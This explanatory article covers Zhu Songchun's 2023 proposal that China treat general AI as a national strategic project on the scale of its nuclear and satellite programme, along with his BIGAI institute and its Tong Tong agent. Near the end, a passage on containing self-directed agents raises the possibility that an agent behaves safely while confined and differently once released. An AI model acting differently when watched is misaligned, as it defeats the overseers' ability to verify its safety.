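# Zhu Songchun's 2023 proposal to make general AI a Chinese national strategic project

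## Zhu Songchun, the body he addressed and the weapons programme he invoked

In March 2023 Zhu Songchun, director of the state-backed Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence (BIGAI), proposed to China's top political advisory body that the state give general AI the status it once gave "two bombs, one satellite". That programme, which ran from the 1950s to the 1970s, built China's nuclear weapons, missiles and first satellite. Zhu called general AI the strategic high ground of international competition in science and technology for the next ten to twenty years, and he wanted the state to plan research, industry and funding for it at the national level.

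The full text of the proposal does not appear to be public. ChinaTalk's newsletter roundup *AI Proposals at ‘Two Sessions’* includes an English translation of a Chinese press report from the time, which alternates between quoting Zhu and paraphrasing him.

### Zhu and his institute

Zhu comes from Ezhou, in Hubei province, and became known for his work in computer vision, the branch of AI that involves getting machines to interpret images. In *Teaching Computers to See*, DeRose (2017) traces his interest in AI to his student days, when a computer competed in a regional chess championship. Zhu told DeRose that tasks like chess are "completely disconnected from reality", and that seeing, which comes naturally to people, is much harder to teach a machine.

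His staff page, Peking University's *Song-Chun Zhu*, lists a bachelor's degree from the University of Science and Technology of China (1991), a Harvard doctorate (1996), short posts at Brown, Stanford and Ohio State, and a move in 2002 to the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), where he became a full professor in 2006. His early work treated vision as a problem in statistics. A 1995 paper on "region competition", which won a test-of-time award in 2013, divided an image into regions by assigning each pixel along a shared border to the region whose statistical model explained it better. In 2003 he and his colleagues won the Marr Prize, then the highest honour in the field, for image parsing, which breaks a picture into its component patterns. Their method moved at random among possible interpretations of the picture, spending most of its time on those that fitted best. From about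 2010 Zhu worked increasingly on what a picture does not show directly, such as what a tool is for, whether a stack of objects will fall, or what a person in the scene intends. South China Morning Post's *Artificial intelligence expert Zhu Songchun to return to China from US* quotes him as saying at a 2019 conference that research into computer vision "opens the gateway to artificial intelligence".

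American public money supported much of this. Zhu was principal investigator on two projects, running from 2010 to 2015 and from 2016 to 2021, under a US Defense Department scheme for multi-university research. In January 2024 the Republican leaders of two House committees opened an inquiry into his grants. They cited a *Newsweek* article's figures of more than $30 million in federal funding for Zhu's projects over his career, including $1.2 million that the Defense Department awarded after he had moved to China (McKenzie 2024, *Republicans Launch Research Security Probe into Former UCLA Scientist*). He had joined a Chinese talent recruitment programme in 2010. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party also objected that the agencies kept paying while he "set up a parallel institute near Wuhan", probably the Lotus Hill Institute, a non-profit vision centre that he founded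 in Ezhou in 2005. The Defense Department replied that the grants involved many researchers, so the total does not show what Zhu himself received.

Zhu returned to China in 2020. Peking University announced that he would lead its Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and that the university was working with the Beijing city government, the central government and other universities to set up a separate institute. That institute was BIGAI, which Peking University's *Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* (2023) describes as a non-profit research body supported by the Beijing Municipal Government and the Ministry of Science and Technology, with Peking and Tsinghua universities as collaborators. Its stated purpose includes "serving national strategies".

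The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, reports in its *Summary of Spotlight on Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence* that BIGAI has room for 1,000 staff. It had recruited some 30 top scientists from leading American and British research universities, several of whom had trained under US government programmes, and it works as one operation with the AI centres at Peking and Tsinghua universities. CSET considers it the only Chinese laboratory that openly makes artificial general intelligence its sole mission.

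Zhu therefore had an institutional interest in his proposal, since BIGAI would be among the first to gain if the state made general AI its top priority. According to CSET, he told high-level state bodies that his own project ranked with the "two bombs, one satellite" programme. According to the press report in ChinaTalk, he asked for that rank to be given to China's development of general AI as a whole, which is a broader and less self-serving request.

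### What a proposal to the CPPCC is

Zhu made the proposal as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference (CPPCC), a national advisory body that meets every March alongside the legislature, the National People's Congress. The Chinese press calls the two meetings the Two Sessions. The CPPCC cannot pass laws, but its members can make speeches, join inspection tours and file proposals.

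A CPPCC proposal is a written opinion or suggestion that requires an answer. Provincial committees have their own rules, modelled on the national ones. The CPPCC Guizhou Provincial Committee's regulations on proposal work, *中国人民政治协商会议贵州省委员会提案工作条例* (2024), show the procedure. Individual members may file proposals, and so may the political parties and mass organisations that take part in the CPPCC, its special committees, its professional sectors, and the small groups into which members divide during the plenary. A proposals committee screens the submissions, and those it registers go to a "handling unit", which must deal with the matter and reply in writing.

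Ministries often handle national proposals, but other bodies can also do so. The Beijing Municipal Government's *北京市人民政府办理人民代表大会代表建议、批评、意见和人民政治协商会议提案办法* (2014) covers proposals from national CPPCC members on matters the city is responsible for, and makes the head of each handling department responsible for the work. Proposals from the session at which Zhu filed his were handed over quickly. Xinhua's *Meeting on handling proposals of CPPCC annual session held in Beijing* (2023) reports that Shi Taifeng, a Politburo member and CPPCC vice-chairman, spoke about handling them at a meeting on 29 March 2023.

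Zhu's proposal was one of 5,621 that the CPPCC received in 2023. It registered 4,791 and reported a "handling rate" of 99.9 percent, according to the chairman's work report, cited by the state broadcaster's international channel (CGTN, 2024). The fullest breakdown is for a later year, in People's Daily (2026). By the evening of 5 March 2026, members and groups had submitted 5,865 proposals, of which the CPPCC registered 5,005, merged 451 with others and downgraded 409 to informal "opinions and suggestions". Individual members had filed about nine in ten of the registered proposals. Screening removes few proposals, and roughly 85 percent were registered in both years.

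The head of the CPPCC proposals committee's office said that screening should leave only proposals that are sound, have some consensus behind them and can be carried out, according to an account reprinted by Beijing Jiaotong University. The proposals still vary widely. ChinaTalk's *Top 10 NPC Delegate Proposals*, on the 2023 Two Sessions, covers subjects from AI to the recognition of couriers' work and the harm that escape rooms do to young people. Other members besides Zhu also had plans for AI that March. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, wanted China to pair a large technology firm with a research institute, following the model of Microsoft and OpenAI. Kou Gang, a professor in Chengdu, wanted emergency state science projects for large AI models.

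The 99.9 percent handling rate measures how many proposals received a reply, not how many were adopted. A ministry can handle a proposal by thanking the member, listing what it is already doing and promising to study the idea. The procedure does not require it to spend money or change a plan, and registration means only that the committee thought the matter fit to send on.

Proposals sometimes influence policy. Chen and Zhao (2021), in *以协商实现治理*, studied proposals that Shanghai's municipal CPPCC chose to post on its website between 2012 and 2020. In their account, proposals gather opinion when a policy is starting, supply specific measures when officials are drafting it, and open a channel for consultation once it is in force. They also found that the quality of proposals varied by member and subject. Because their sample was municipal and selected for publication, it cannot be used to estimate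 how likely a request on the scale of Zhu's is to influence policy.

### Two bombs, one satellite

The Chinese word 弹 covers both bombs and missiles, and the two "bombs" are nuclear weapons and the missiles to carry them. Mao Zedong told the Communist Party's Secretariat in January 1955 that he intended to develop atomic bombs, after President Eisenhower threatened nuclear strikes on Fujian province during the first Taiwan Strait crisis. In 1956 Premier Zhou Enlai, Marshal Nie Rongzhen and other senior leaders called in hundreds of experts to draw up a plan for science up to 1967. The government also created a machine-building ministry for the nuclear industry that year. Mao formally announced the plan for bombs, missiles and satellites in 1958.

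Much of the weapons programme's early knowledge came from the Soviet Union. Under a 1957 agreement, Moscow was to supply a prototype weapon and technical data, and the two countries were to exchange hundreds of scientists. Khrushchev decided in June 1959 to stop helping. The prototype never arrived, and the Soviet Union recalled more than 1,400 advisers who had been working on some 200 projects. China continued alone and called the effort Project 596, after the year and month of Khrushchev's decision.

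The Second Ministry of Machine Building oversaw China's nuclear industry, and an institute in Beijing did the physics. A plant at Lanzhou enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion and had enough for a bomb by January 1964. Tens of thousands of labourers and prisoners spent four years building the test site at Lop Nur in Xinjiang. Commitment to the project was less steady than the later legend suggests. Senior officials disagreed in 1961 and 1962 over whether to continue, and the dispute ended only in November 1962, when a central committee under Zhou, Nie and others took charge.

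The programme produced results quickly. China exploded its first atomic bomb, with a yield of 22 kilotons, on 16 October 1964. On 27 October 1966, a Dongfeng-2 missile delivered a live nuclear warhead. The first full hydrogen bomb test, at 3.3 megatons, came on 17 June 1967, 32 months after the first atomic test. On 24 April 1970, China became the fifth country to launch a satellite on its own rocket.

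Scientists who had returned from abroad were central to the weapons programme. In 1999 the government gave medals to 23 people for their part in it. Nineteen had studied abroad, ten of them in the United States, including the rocket engineer Qian Xuesen, who had been at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Caltech. Zhu earned his first degree in China and his doctorate in the United States, and he runs a state-backed institute. CSET describes him as a celebrated returned "strategic scientist".

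During the Cultural Revolution, radicals treated researchers with overseas degrees as spies, which put many of the programme's people in danger. By September 1971 the authorities had persecuted more than 4,000 staff at the nuclear centre in Qinghai; over 310 were left permanently disabled, more than 40 killed themselves, and five were executed. In 1968 one faction of Red Guards beat to death Yao Tongbin, a leading missile-materials specialist with a doctorate from Birmingham. Zhou Enlai protected a few scientists, including Qian, by putting their names on a special list.

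The programme also left a precedent for scientists who want the state to act. In 1986 four of its veterans proposed to Deng Xiaoping, then China's paramount leader, that the country develop advanced technologies, and with his approval the government launched what became the 863 Program. Unlike Zhu's proposal, which was one of 5,621, theirs went directly to the leader who could approve it.

### Two readings of 通用人工智能

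Success in general AI is harder to define than success in a nuclear test at Lop Nur, where a device either exploded or did not. Even the Chinese term for general AI, 通用人工智能, has two common English translations.

ChinaTalk translated the term in Zhu's proposal as "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, which usually means AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. CSET's translators used "general purpose artificial intelligence" for a later interview with Zhu, *The Race to General Purpose Artificial Intelligence*, which Yuan (2025) conducted for an outlet of the state-run China News Service. In a footnote, they accept that either translation is possible. They prefer theirs because Chinese writers who use the term usually mean a broadly capable form of AI, whereas they think AGI implies AI that resembles human cognition.

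The translators' reason concerns Chinese usage in general, and it fits Zhu poorly. In the interview that the footnote accompanies, he requires general AI to complete an unlimited range of tasks, identify on its own what needs doing, and make decisions based on values. He also wants machines and humans to share an equivalent space of expression, which is close to the resemblance that the translators thought most writers did not intend. BIGAI's English *About Us* page has "Artificial General Intelligence" in its heading, and CGTN (2024) also used AGI when Zhu spoke to reporters at the 2024 Two Sessions. AGI is therefore the better supported translation of what Zhu himself meant, but it is less clear that the officials who received his proposal understood the term as he did.

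Specialists have not settled on one English translation of the Chinese term. *China’s Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022), which the translators cite for a fuller discussion, puts "general" in quotation marks in its subtitle. CSET's *China’s Cognitive AI Research* translates the same characters as "General Purpose AI" and traces the idea in state policy back to the 2017 national AI plan. CSET's *Wuhan’s AI Development* uses "AGI". "General AI" is compatible with either reading.

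The choice changes what Zhu seems to have asked for. If he meant AGI, he wanted the state to mobilise to build a machine that did not yet exist, as it had once done for the bomb. On the other reading, he wanted top priority for a broad class of capable systems, and ChatGPT, released a few months earlier, could count as an early example. A ministry could do much of the latter through ordinary industrial policy.

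How the term is read also affects how much later documents can prove. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, an analysis from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, takes the term to mean AGI and concludes that the pursuit of AGI is a top-priority project in the party's technology planning. If the officials who wrote those plans meant only broadly useful AI, the same six characters are weak evidence for that conclusion.

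## What the proposal asked for and why

### What survives of the text

The fullest record of Zhu's request is the press report that ChinaTalk translated in March 2023, just after the CPPCC session opened on the 4th. Chinese-language searches do not turn up the original article, so readers cannot compare the English with the Chinese. However, ChinaTalk's English for another item in the same roundup closely matches the main suggestion Zhou Hongyi made in a *China Securities Journal* interview (Peng, 2023, *AI大模型技术攻关需产研协同创新*). That is some reason to trust the translation of Zhu's item as well, though it doesn't show how accurately the Chinese reporter summarised Zhu.

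The reporter quotes only four sentences from Zhu directly, which contain much of his argument, and paraphrases both of his requests. The figures for American spending appear in a paragraph that mentions neither Zhu nor the proposal. It is unclear whether the quotations come from the proposal or from an interview about it. "Moonshot" is ChinaTalk's word for the plan, and one of its writers added the bracketed remark about American and Chinese racing to the translated text.

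### The requests

Zhu asked the state to raise the development of general AI to the level of a present-day "two bombs, one satellite", so that China could take the lead in technology and industry. He also asked for national planning of clusters for research, industry and investment funds. These were to cover "the whole chain", which in Chinese industrial policy usually means every stage from basic research to finished products. On that reading, Zhu wanted the central government to plan the laboratories, the companies that would use their results and the money for both as one system.

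The clusters also had to be "domestically controlled", which matched the political priorities of that week. On 5 March Xi Jinping told Jiangsu's delegation to the National People's Congress that China had to speed up its progress towards self-reliance in science and technology. A commentary in the party journal *Qiushi*, *加快实现高水平科技自立自强是推动高质量发展的必由之路* (2023), said that whoever achieved such self-reliance would gain the advantage over other countries. The requirement also had practical significance, since foreign companies had a near-monopoly of the hardware and software underlying large AI models, according to Kou Gang, whose own proposal is in ChinaTalk's roundup.

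Zhu explained the danger more fully three years later, in a speech at the World AI Conference that appeared online as *朱松纯两万字演讲* (2026). He said that in June 2026 the US government, citing national security, had required the American company Anthropic to suspend foreign users' access to its most advanced models. He took this as proof that countries could no longer count on buying American AI, and that a country's ability to keep its position would depend on having a complete set of hardware and software under its own control.

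The reported text gives no budget, lead agency, deadline or test of success. Zhu's remark that general AI will be the high ground of competition for ten to twenty years is the closest it comes to a date, but it sets no target. The text also does not specify whether companies or state institutes should lead, or which technical approach to fund. The full proposal may cover some of these points. The report's brevity only partly explains the omissions, because the item on Kou in the same roundup names two ministries and the bodies that would release special funds.

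These gaps matter because the weapons programme's rank came with its own ministry and a committee under the premier. The state could accept Zhu's proposal in name by calling general AI a top priority, yet create nothing comparable and leave every existing budget unchanged.

### The argument for urgency

Zhu began his case with ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI had released in November 2022. Six months earlier, he said, many experts in China had thought AGI was unreachable, but now the public felt it was within reach. Jiang, in *ChatGPT is a ‘moon landing’ moment for AI, Chinese experts say*, found similar excitement among Chinese specialists and investors, but also warnings that wrong answers and high costs could limit the chatbot.

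Zhu described a change of mood. He did not say that ChatGPT was a step towards AGI, and he rejects large language models, the kind of system behind it, as a route to AGI. He was therefore using the excitement over ChatGPT to win support for a goal that he thought its technology could not reach. The timing was still good. When Zhu asked in early March for general AI to be given the highest rank, it was not yet an explicit priority. According to Heide, in *Beijing Policy Interest in General Artificial Intelligence is Growing*, the 2017 national AI plan and the documents that followed it rarely mentioned general systems, and senior policymakers first signalled a change in late April 2023.

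He next argued that the effects would be very wide. The reporter's paraphrase lists the military, industry, social governance and "cognitive confrontation", a term for contests over what people perceive and believe, including propaganda and other influence operations. The report gives no examples. Other Chinese scholars who wrote after ChatGPT's release were more specific. In *A Reshaped World?*, translated by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, scholars from Huaqiao University argued that leadership in AI would affect the distribution of world power through standard-setting, productivity growth and control of information. Zhu Rongsheng, an expert at Tsinghua University's strategy and security centre, and Su Shi, an undergraduate at Chang'an University, observed in *人工智能全球安全治理的发展态势与新动向* (2023) that the public debate about ChatGPT already included its possible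 effects on military operations.

In his most quoted line, which belongs to this part of the argument, Zhu said that the influence of AGI was equivalent to that of the "atomic bomb" in information technology. Tatlow (2023), in *HOW THE U.S. FUNDED CHINA'S AI AMBITIONS*, said in *Newsweek* that Zhu had compared AI research to the development of the atomic bomb "in terms of military importance". That reading has some basis, because the military comes first in the paraphrased list, but in ChinaTalk's translation the sentence is about influence within a field of technology and mentions no weapon except the bomb. The line is a claim about how much AGI would change, and is separate from Zhu's comparison with the "two bombs, one satellite" weapons programme, which concerns how the state should treat AGI.

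Zhu said that if China were the first to achieve a truly generally intelligent entity, this would be the "ace in the hole" of international competition in science and technology. The idea was familiar to his audience. *China's "New Generation" AI-Brain Project* (Hannas and Chang, 2021) notes that Chinese leaders already spoke of seeking a "first-mover advantage" in AI. In the reported text, Zhu doesn't explain why coming first would matter so much or how long the lead would last. His quoted remarks don't include the argument, common elsewhere, that AGI could speed up its own further development, so that a small lead would grow.

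The "Two bombs, one satellite" precedent that Zhu invoked is a good reason to catch up with rivals but a much weaker one to race for first place. China was the fifth country to test a nuclear weapon and the fifth to launch a satellite on its own rocket, and it still gained a deterrent. The precedent applies to a country that cannot do without a technology its rivals possess.

Zhu ended his argument with the need for China to catch up with the United States, which was putting large sums into the field. He said the gap between the two countries "may continue to widen" and that he hoped to draw China's attention to it. "Continue" implies that he thought the gap was already growing, but he offered no measure of it in the reported text.

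### The figures for American spending

The report, citing "public reports", says Microsoft had invested more than $3 billion in OpenAI by 2022 and would invest another $10 billion over the next few years. These figures appear between two passages attributed to Zhu, so they may have come from him, but the reporter could equally have added them.

The two figures were sound by the standards of the time. Microsoft announced a "multiyear, multibillion dollar" investment in January 2023 without naming a sum, and the $10 billion figure came from press reports. Microsoft later told shareholders that its commitments to OpenAI totaled $13 billion, the sum of the two figures.

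The other figure is much harder to assess. The report says that the United States had put more than $2 billion into university laboratories for AGI research in recent years, citing only "a credible public document". Without the document's name, nobody can tell which years the figure covers or which laboratories it includes. The choice of laboratories could change the total enormously. Much of the research funded by Zhu's own federal grants, for instance, was on computer vision. The total could easily reach $2 billion if such grants count as AGI spending, but it is hard to see where so much money would have come from if only projects that named AGI as their aim count.

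Even if both figures are right, they do not establish that America was spending more than China, because the report includes no Chinese figure for comparison. They also mix two kinds of money. Microsoft is a private company, and its investment is evidence of what a commercial partnership can raise, which is the lesson Zhou Hongyi drew from it in his own proposal. Zhu concluded from the same example that the state should plan the field. That conclusion requires a reason to think that Chinese companies and investors would not develop the field unprompted, and the reported argument does not include one.

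In 2023 Zhu treated American spending as a reason to hurry, but by 2026 he saw it as partly driven by salesmanship that China should see through. In a speech that year he called the "AGI race" a grand narrative that, together with a market bubble, had drawn the world's capital into American data centres, power grids and chip plants. He compared it with the internet bubble of 1999, which burst but left the United States with fibre-optic networks and a generation of skilled workers. He also accused Washington of launching an "AI Manhattan Project" to use AGI as a strategic weapon against China. He still concluded that China had to build AGI, with technology it controlled.

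### How far the weapons comparison holds

General AI has no agreed specification, so no test can settle whether it has been achieved the way a test at Lop Nur could settle whether a nuclear bomb worked. In the 2026 speech, Zhu still said China needed to reach its own judgement on fundamental questions, including how to define AGI and which technical path leads to it. He has proposed a test, but he heads one of the competing laboratories, and the test follows his own account of what intelligence is.

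Mobilisation is riskier without a specification. A state that concentrates its best people on one design gains a great deal if the design is right, but has fewer people left to try anything else if it is wrong. Science and Technology Daily's *直面基础研究难点、用梅西解释ChatGPT……科技部部长王志刚回应热点* (2023) reports that on the day after the CPPCC opened, Wang Zhigang, then the science minister, told journalists that basic research often has unclear paths, uncertain methods and a high rate of failure, and called for conditions that tolerate failure. Wang was speaking of basic research in general, but his description fits AGI in 2023 far better than it fits a nuclear weapon in 1959, when the physics was known and the hard part was producing the material and engineering the device.

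The state was also the only customer for a bomb, whereas AI has buyers throughout the economy. Bai Chunli, a former president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, said at a conference in May 2023 that demand from the economy and society had become the main force behind AI's development, according to Huanqiu's *中科院原院长白春礼:2030年我国人工智能核心产业规模将超过1万亿元* (2023). Zhou made a similar point to Peng when he credited ChatGPT's success to a product that met a real need and was easy to use. Zhu's own request for industry clusters presupposes commercial customers. Unlike the weapons ministry, a national programme for general AI would therefore have to compete for researchers and computing power with companies that already had products to sell.

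China's weapons scientists also knew that their goal was achievable, which made their programme a reasonable bet. The United States and the Soviet Union had both exploded nuclear devices before Mao decided to build one, and the first Soviet satellite was in orbit before he announced China's. Nobody had built AGI by March 2023, so the comparison fails on this point. A programme to match ChatGPT would have resembled the weapons programme quite closely, with a foreign success to study and reproduce, but that was not what Zhu wanted.

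The comparison with the bomb is stronger as a claim that Zhu's project was equally important, which is how CSET interprets it. A country's leaders can decide that a field deserves their attention before it has a finished specification, and they had practical reasons to attend to this one. Although Bai stressed market demand, he also said that AI research needs large, advanced platforms that can absorb a great deal of money and labour. He recommended using the "new national system", the current official form of the whole-nation mobilisation used to build the bomb.

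Zhang Zhihua (2023), a Peking University academic, gave a more specific reason that April. He wrote that general AI requires so much computing power and data that independent developers will feel they have no chance and will never gain the engineering experience the country needs them to have. He wanted the state to build a large public platform for computing and data so that these developers could take part. He also thought China had too few first-rate people in algorithms and engineering, and blamed this partly on the barriers between its computer science and statistics departments.

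Under Zhang's remedy, the state would pay for what every research group needs and let each choose its own method, which suggests a way to coordinate research when nobody knows the right design. The history of China's atomic bomb partly supports coordination, since the programme wavered until a central body took charge. But a shared computing platform is very different from Project 596, and a government can provide one through ordinary science policy. Zhu's nationally planned clusters could have been either a shared platform or part of a centrally run programme. His comparison with the bomb is an effective way to get attention but a poor guide to organising the research.

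### Zhu's interest and the absence of safety

BIGAI stood to benefit from Zhu's request and gained official standing in the year he made it. According to its brochure, *迈向通用人工智能*, the institute and Peking University set up a state key laboratory for general AI in 2023, with Zhu as director. A joint training plan he had initiated also started that year with the support of the Ministry of Education. In March 2024, according to China Central Television's *委员通道丨朱松纯* (2024), he told reporters at the Great Hall of the People that eight more institutions had joined the plan's doctoral programme, and that it was meant to form "a strategic force" able to represent the country.

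The brochure gives only the year for the laboratory and the training plan, and both would have taken time to approve, so they are no evidence that the proposal worked. They do show how closely Zhu's advice to the state matched the growth of his own organisation. That makes support from people with less at stake more important, and Bai's call for national mobilisation provides some. The reported request also does not favour BIGAI's methods, so national funds for general AI could have gone largely to companies building the large language models Zhu objects to.

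The other criticism is that the reported text has nothing about accidents, misuse or how people would keep control of a machine with general intelligence. A reader of ChinaTalk's roundup called the lack of AI safety in the members' plans "quite worrisome". The criticism is accurate for Zhu but too sweeping for the roundup as a whole, since Kou raised legal risks and another member warned of hackers using ChatGPT. The subject was familiar enough for Zhu to raise, since Wang called on Chinese scientists and companies to use AI ethically the day after the session opened (Zhang, 2023, *Minister calls on scientists for responsible use of AI*, *China Daily*).

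The absence of safety from the reported proposal matters more because Zhu compared AGI with the atomic bomb, listed its military effects and urged China to get there first. Anyone who accepts those premises has a strong motive to cut short whatever slows the work down, including safety tests. CSET says BIGAI puts China, in principle, on the same footing as the American and British companies pursuing AGI, and so raises concerns about safety and national security. Still, a short press report is weak evidence of what the proposal left out, since Zhu may have written about safety in a part the reporter did not cover.

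Zhu mentioned safety a year later, in March 2024, when he said he believed that China could find a technical path suited to its own conditions that would "enable the safe development of AGI and benefit humanity" (translated in Ma, Cheng and colleagues, *What CPPCC members say*, 2024). This came at the end of a statement about competition and training talent, and neither the English nor the Chinese report records him proposing any measure to achieve it. The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so a listener could have taken him to mean protection from foreign pressure as easily as protection from AI. In his 2026 speech, he mentioned the fear that AI could wipe out humanity only as one of two extremes that public opinion swings between, the other being the belief that AI can do anything.

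## The kind of AI Zhu wanted the state to fund

Zhu cited ChatGPT and OpenAI's funding as reasons for China to hurry, but he had founded BIGAI on the premise that large language models are a dead end. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) quotes him as saying that adding parameters to existing models "cannot achieve general artificial intelligence". He likened China's achievements in such models to climbing Everest when the goal is to reach the moon.

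Zhu did not contradict himself, since a country can fear a rival's momentum and still think the rival has chosen the wrong approach. But OpenAI's success was evidence that funding language models produces results, not that funding Zhu's method would, so a ministry persuaded by his example would most naturally have funded a Chinese ChatGPT.

### Small data, big task

Zhu calls the usual approach "big data, small task", in which a system learns a narrow job from a great many examples. He calls his own approach "small data, big task". He wants a system that can learn many jobs from few examples because it already has a working model of objects, causes and people's intentions. According to *Framework, Prototype, Definition and Benchmark*, the abstract of his talk at the machine-learning conference ICLR, he helped pioneer the data-heavy approach from the early 1990s and has argued for the alternative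 since 2010.

He illustrates the difference by comparing a parrot, which can mimic many words, with a crow, which achieves its own goals in the real world. The comparison appears in a 2025 feature from the journal *Science* that BIGAI and Peking University supported, reprinted in BIGAI's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破*. *AI: The Era of Big Integration*, an essay from his years at UCLA, also devotes a chapter to the crow. The essay tries to unite vision, language, robotics and even morality in one framework.

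*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024), a paper Zhu co-wrote, gives the example of a cup dangerously near the edge of a table, which shows how the two approaches differ in practice. An engineer using the data-heavy approach would collect thousands of labelled pictures and train a system to report "cup near edge". Someone would also have to train a system to move the cup, and recognising a vase near the edge of a shelf may require new pictures.

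Zhu's agent would start with a description of the whole room, including where things are, what supports them and how they change over time. It would know from physics that a knock could send the cup to the floor. Because it values safety, it would move the cup without being asked. The same knowledge would apply to the vase. Peng and colleagues call this sequence the "value-causality-behavior chain".

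They define a task formally as a pair, T = (φ_initial, φ_target). Each φ is the set of possible world states s in which certain features fᵢ have the required values tᵢ, written φ = {s | fᵢ(s) = tᵢ for every i}. For the cup, one feature might be whether it stands within five centimetres of the edge, which is true in the initial set and false in the target set. The agent can succeed by putting the cup in any safe place. Social tasks work the same way, except that the features include people's beliefs, expressed as probabilities. New combinations of objects and features give an endless supply of tasks.

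Zhu's slogan fits the image classifiers of 2010 better than it fits language models. A single language model can translate, summarise and write code, and Peng and colleagues accept that such models generalise across tasks within language. The phrase "small data" also leaves out the work of building the agent's model of physics, its values and the simulated rooms in which it practises. This engineering replaces much of the work of collecting examples.

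### Three marks of general AI

Since at least the 2024 Two Sessions, Zhu has described general AI by three marks: unlimited tasks, finding tasks for itself, and decisions driven by its own values. He gave them to reporters there, according to Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality* (2024).

Peng and colleagues defend the demand for unlimited tasks by asking how many would be enough. They argue that if 100 tasks do not make a system general, neither do 101, and the same holds for any other number. That is a good reason not to define generality by a count, but it also means that no test can show that a system meets this demand. They concede that a tester can only try a finite sample of tasks.

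The other two marks are related. An agent in a family home may come across a crying baby, or a small child who asks for sharp scissors, and no list of rules can cover every case. Zhu would give the machine standing preferences, such as tidiness over mess or cooperation over competition, so that it can work out what needs doing. In CGTN's *Chinese philosophy aligns well with development of AI* (2023), he says that machines without needs do not know what to do. He calls the value system the machine's "heart", a term he takes from the philosopher Wang Yangming.

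A machine that chooses its own tasks is harder to control than one that waits for instructions. Peng and colleagues therefore want systems independent of the agent to constrain what it does. When the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell raised the problem with Zhu on a 2023 panel, Zhu proposed confining agents in a "cage" at first and loosening the limits on their abilities and values as they proved safe. The press report of his CPPCC proposal from the same year does not mention this idea. The plan's weak point is proving that an agent is safe, because it could behave well in the cage and differently outside it.

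### What BIGAI built, and who checked it

BIGAI presented a virtual child called Tong Tong at an exhibition in Beijing in early 2024. According to the South China Morning Post's *World’s first AI child unveiled in Beijing by award-winning Chinese scientist*, visitors could see Tong Tong, when programmed to like tidiness, straighten a crooked picture frame unprompted and fetch a stool if the frame was too high. If someone spilled milk, it found a towel and wiped up the spill.

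The stool is the most impressive detail because it shows the agent taking an intermediate step towards a goal. But the newspaper does not report how many such steps the programmers had prepared or how often the agent failed, and the agent's liking for tidiness was a setting. A BIGAI video also claimed that Tong Tong has a mind and its own "joy, anger and sorrow", but a demonstration of housework cannot establish that.

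In remarks transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, Zhu described how his team enlarged the world of its agent, Tong Tong. It began at a table of toys, then got a room to move around in, an apartment with a simulated family, a kindergarten and finally a virtual town, where it had to go back and forth between people to find out who was responsible for a cat. In 2024 BIGAI rated Tong Tong at the level of a three- or four-year-old. Tencent Tech reports that by July 2026 the team put some of its abilities at the level of a five- or six-year-old, using its own method of assessment. According to BIGAI's brochure, Tong Tong was also among the major achievements at a Beijing technology forum and appeared in the city government's 2024 work report, though these honours don't measure how well the agent works.

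The ratings are based on the Tong Test, which Zhu's group also designed. It covers vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning, with five levels of difficulty in each. A sixth scale measures values, also in five levels, from survival needs up to the good of the group. Clearing a table might require level 2 in vision and values and level 3 in movement and reasoning. An agent's level on each scale is the level of the hardest task it can complete, so its result is a list of six numbers. The tester observes values by setting no goal and watching what the agent chooses to do, as with the cup.

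Peng and colleagues describe this design but report no scores. Their platform also includes an adapter that supplies any ability a model lacks, so it is hard to tell how much of a language model's result would be its own. Ben Goertzel, an American researcher who helped to popularise the term AGI, said in Mindplex's *The Tong test for AGI* that such tests are useful as long as nobody treats them as "definitive measurement devices". BIGAI built the agent, wrote the test and announced the result, so the comparison with a child's age remains its own claim.

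*TongSIM* (2025) gives outsiders more to examine. It introduces an open-source simulator with 115 indoor scenes and large urban environments, in which the researchers tested agents built on language models and on reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The agents did well on particular tasks but had serious trouble with long plans, complex spatial reasoning and social norms. This result supports Zhu's criticism of other people's systems, but *TongSIM* does not claim in its conclusions that Tong Tong does better.

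The largest project is a "large-scale social simulator", led by the Peking University institute in Wuhan, where Zhu is chief scientist. It had reached version 1.0 by October 2024. The program combines data on individuals, groups and public services, fills a three-dimensional city with artificial inhabitants, and predicts how they would respond to a decision. A BIGAI laboratory head quoted by CSET spoke of a virtual society of millions. The Wuhan institute's *Science杂志报道中国科研团队AGI突破* (2025) says the model reproduces about 200 square miles of the city's Optics Valley district and is meant to improve planning and emergency response.

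Zhu presents the simulator as a way to run experiments that social scientists cannot run on real people. Science and Technology Daily repeats the developers' claims that the simulator projects social development accurately and is ahead of foreign technology in several areas, but cites no forecast that anyone compared with later events. Without such a comparison, its accuracy is unknown. CSET infers that the simulator is part of a design for "total management" of society and could spread nationwide. Zhu himself named monitoring population flows as one use.

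Language models have meanwhile become important in social simulation. *Large-Scale Social Simulators*, a Chinese review of the field, says that agents built on language models handle language, context and role-play much better than agents with hand-written rules. Its main example is AgentSociety, a different simulator from Zhu's.

### Zhu's public case after March 2023

Zhu kept making his case from within the CPPCC. Zhang (2024) reports in *CPPCC hosts science lecture on general AI* that more than 800 people attended Zhu's lecture for the body, and that the audience asked about attacks on AI and how to control it. At the Two Sessions that March, Zhu called talent the key to winning the competition. He also described everyday uses for agents like Tong Tong, including housework and elderly care, according to CGTN (2024).

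By January 2025 his criticism had shifted from China's lag to its habit of following others. He told Yuan that an American "narrative" presented data, computing power and chips as barriers no other country could overcome, which discouraged rivals and drew capital to the United States. He also criticised the "Battle of the Hundred Models" of 2023, in which Chinese companies rushed out imitative products and, he said, wasted resources. He wanted China to try several routes to general AI at once, including his own. Although he advocated small data, he also considered the large amount of data from China's population a national advantage in training models.

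The same month, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a new chatbot that seemed to rival ChatGPT, at a reported training cost of under $6 million. This supported Zhu's claim that enormous computing power was not the only way forward. But DeepSeek's system was a large language model, the approach he regarded as a dead end.

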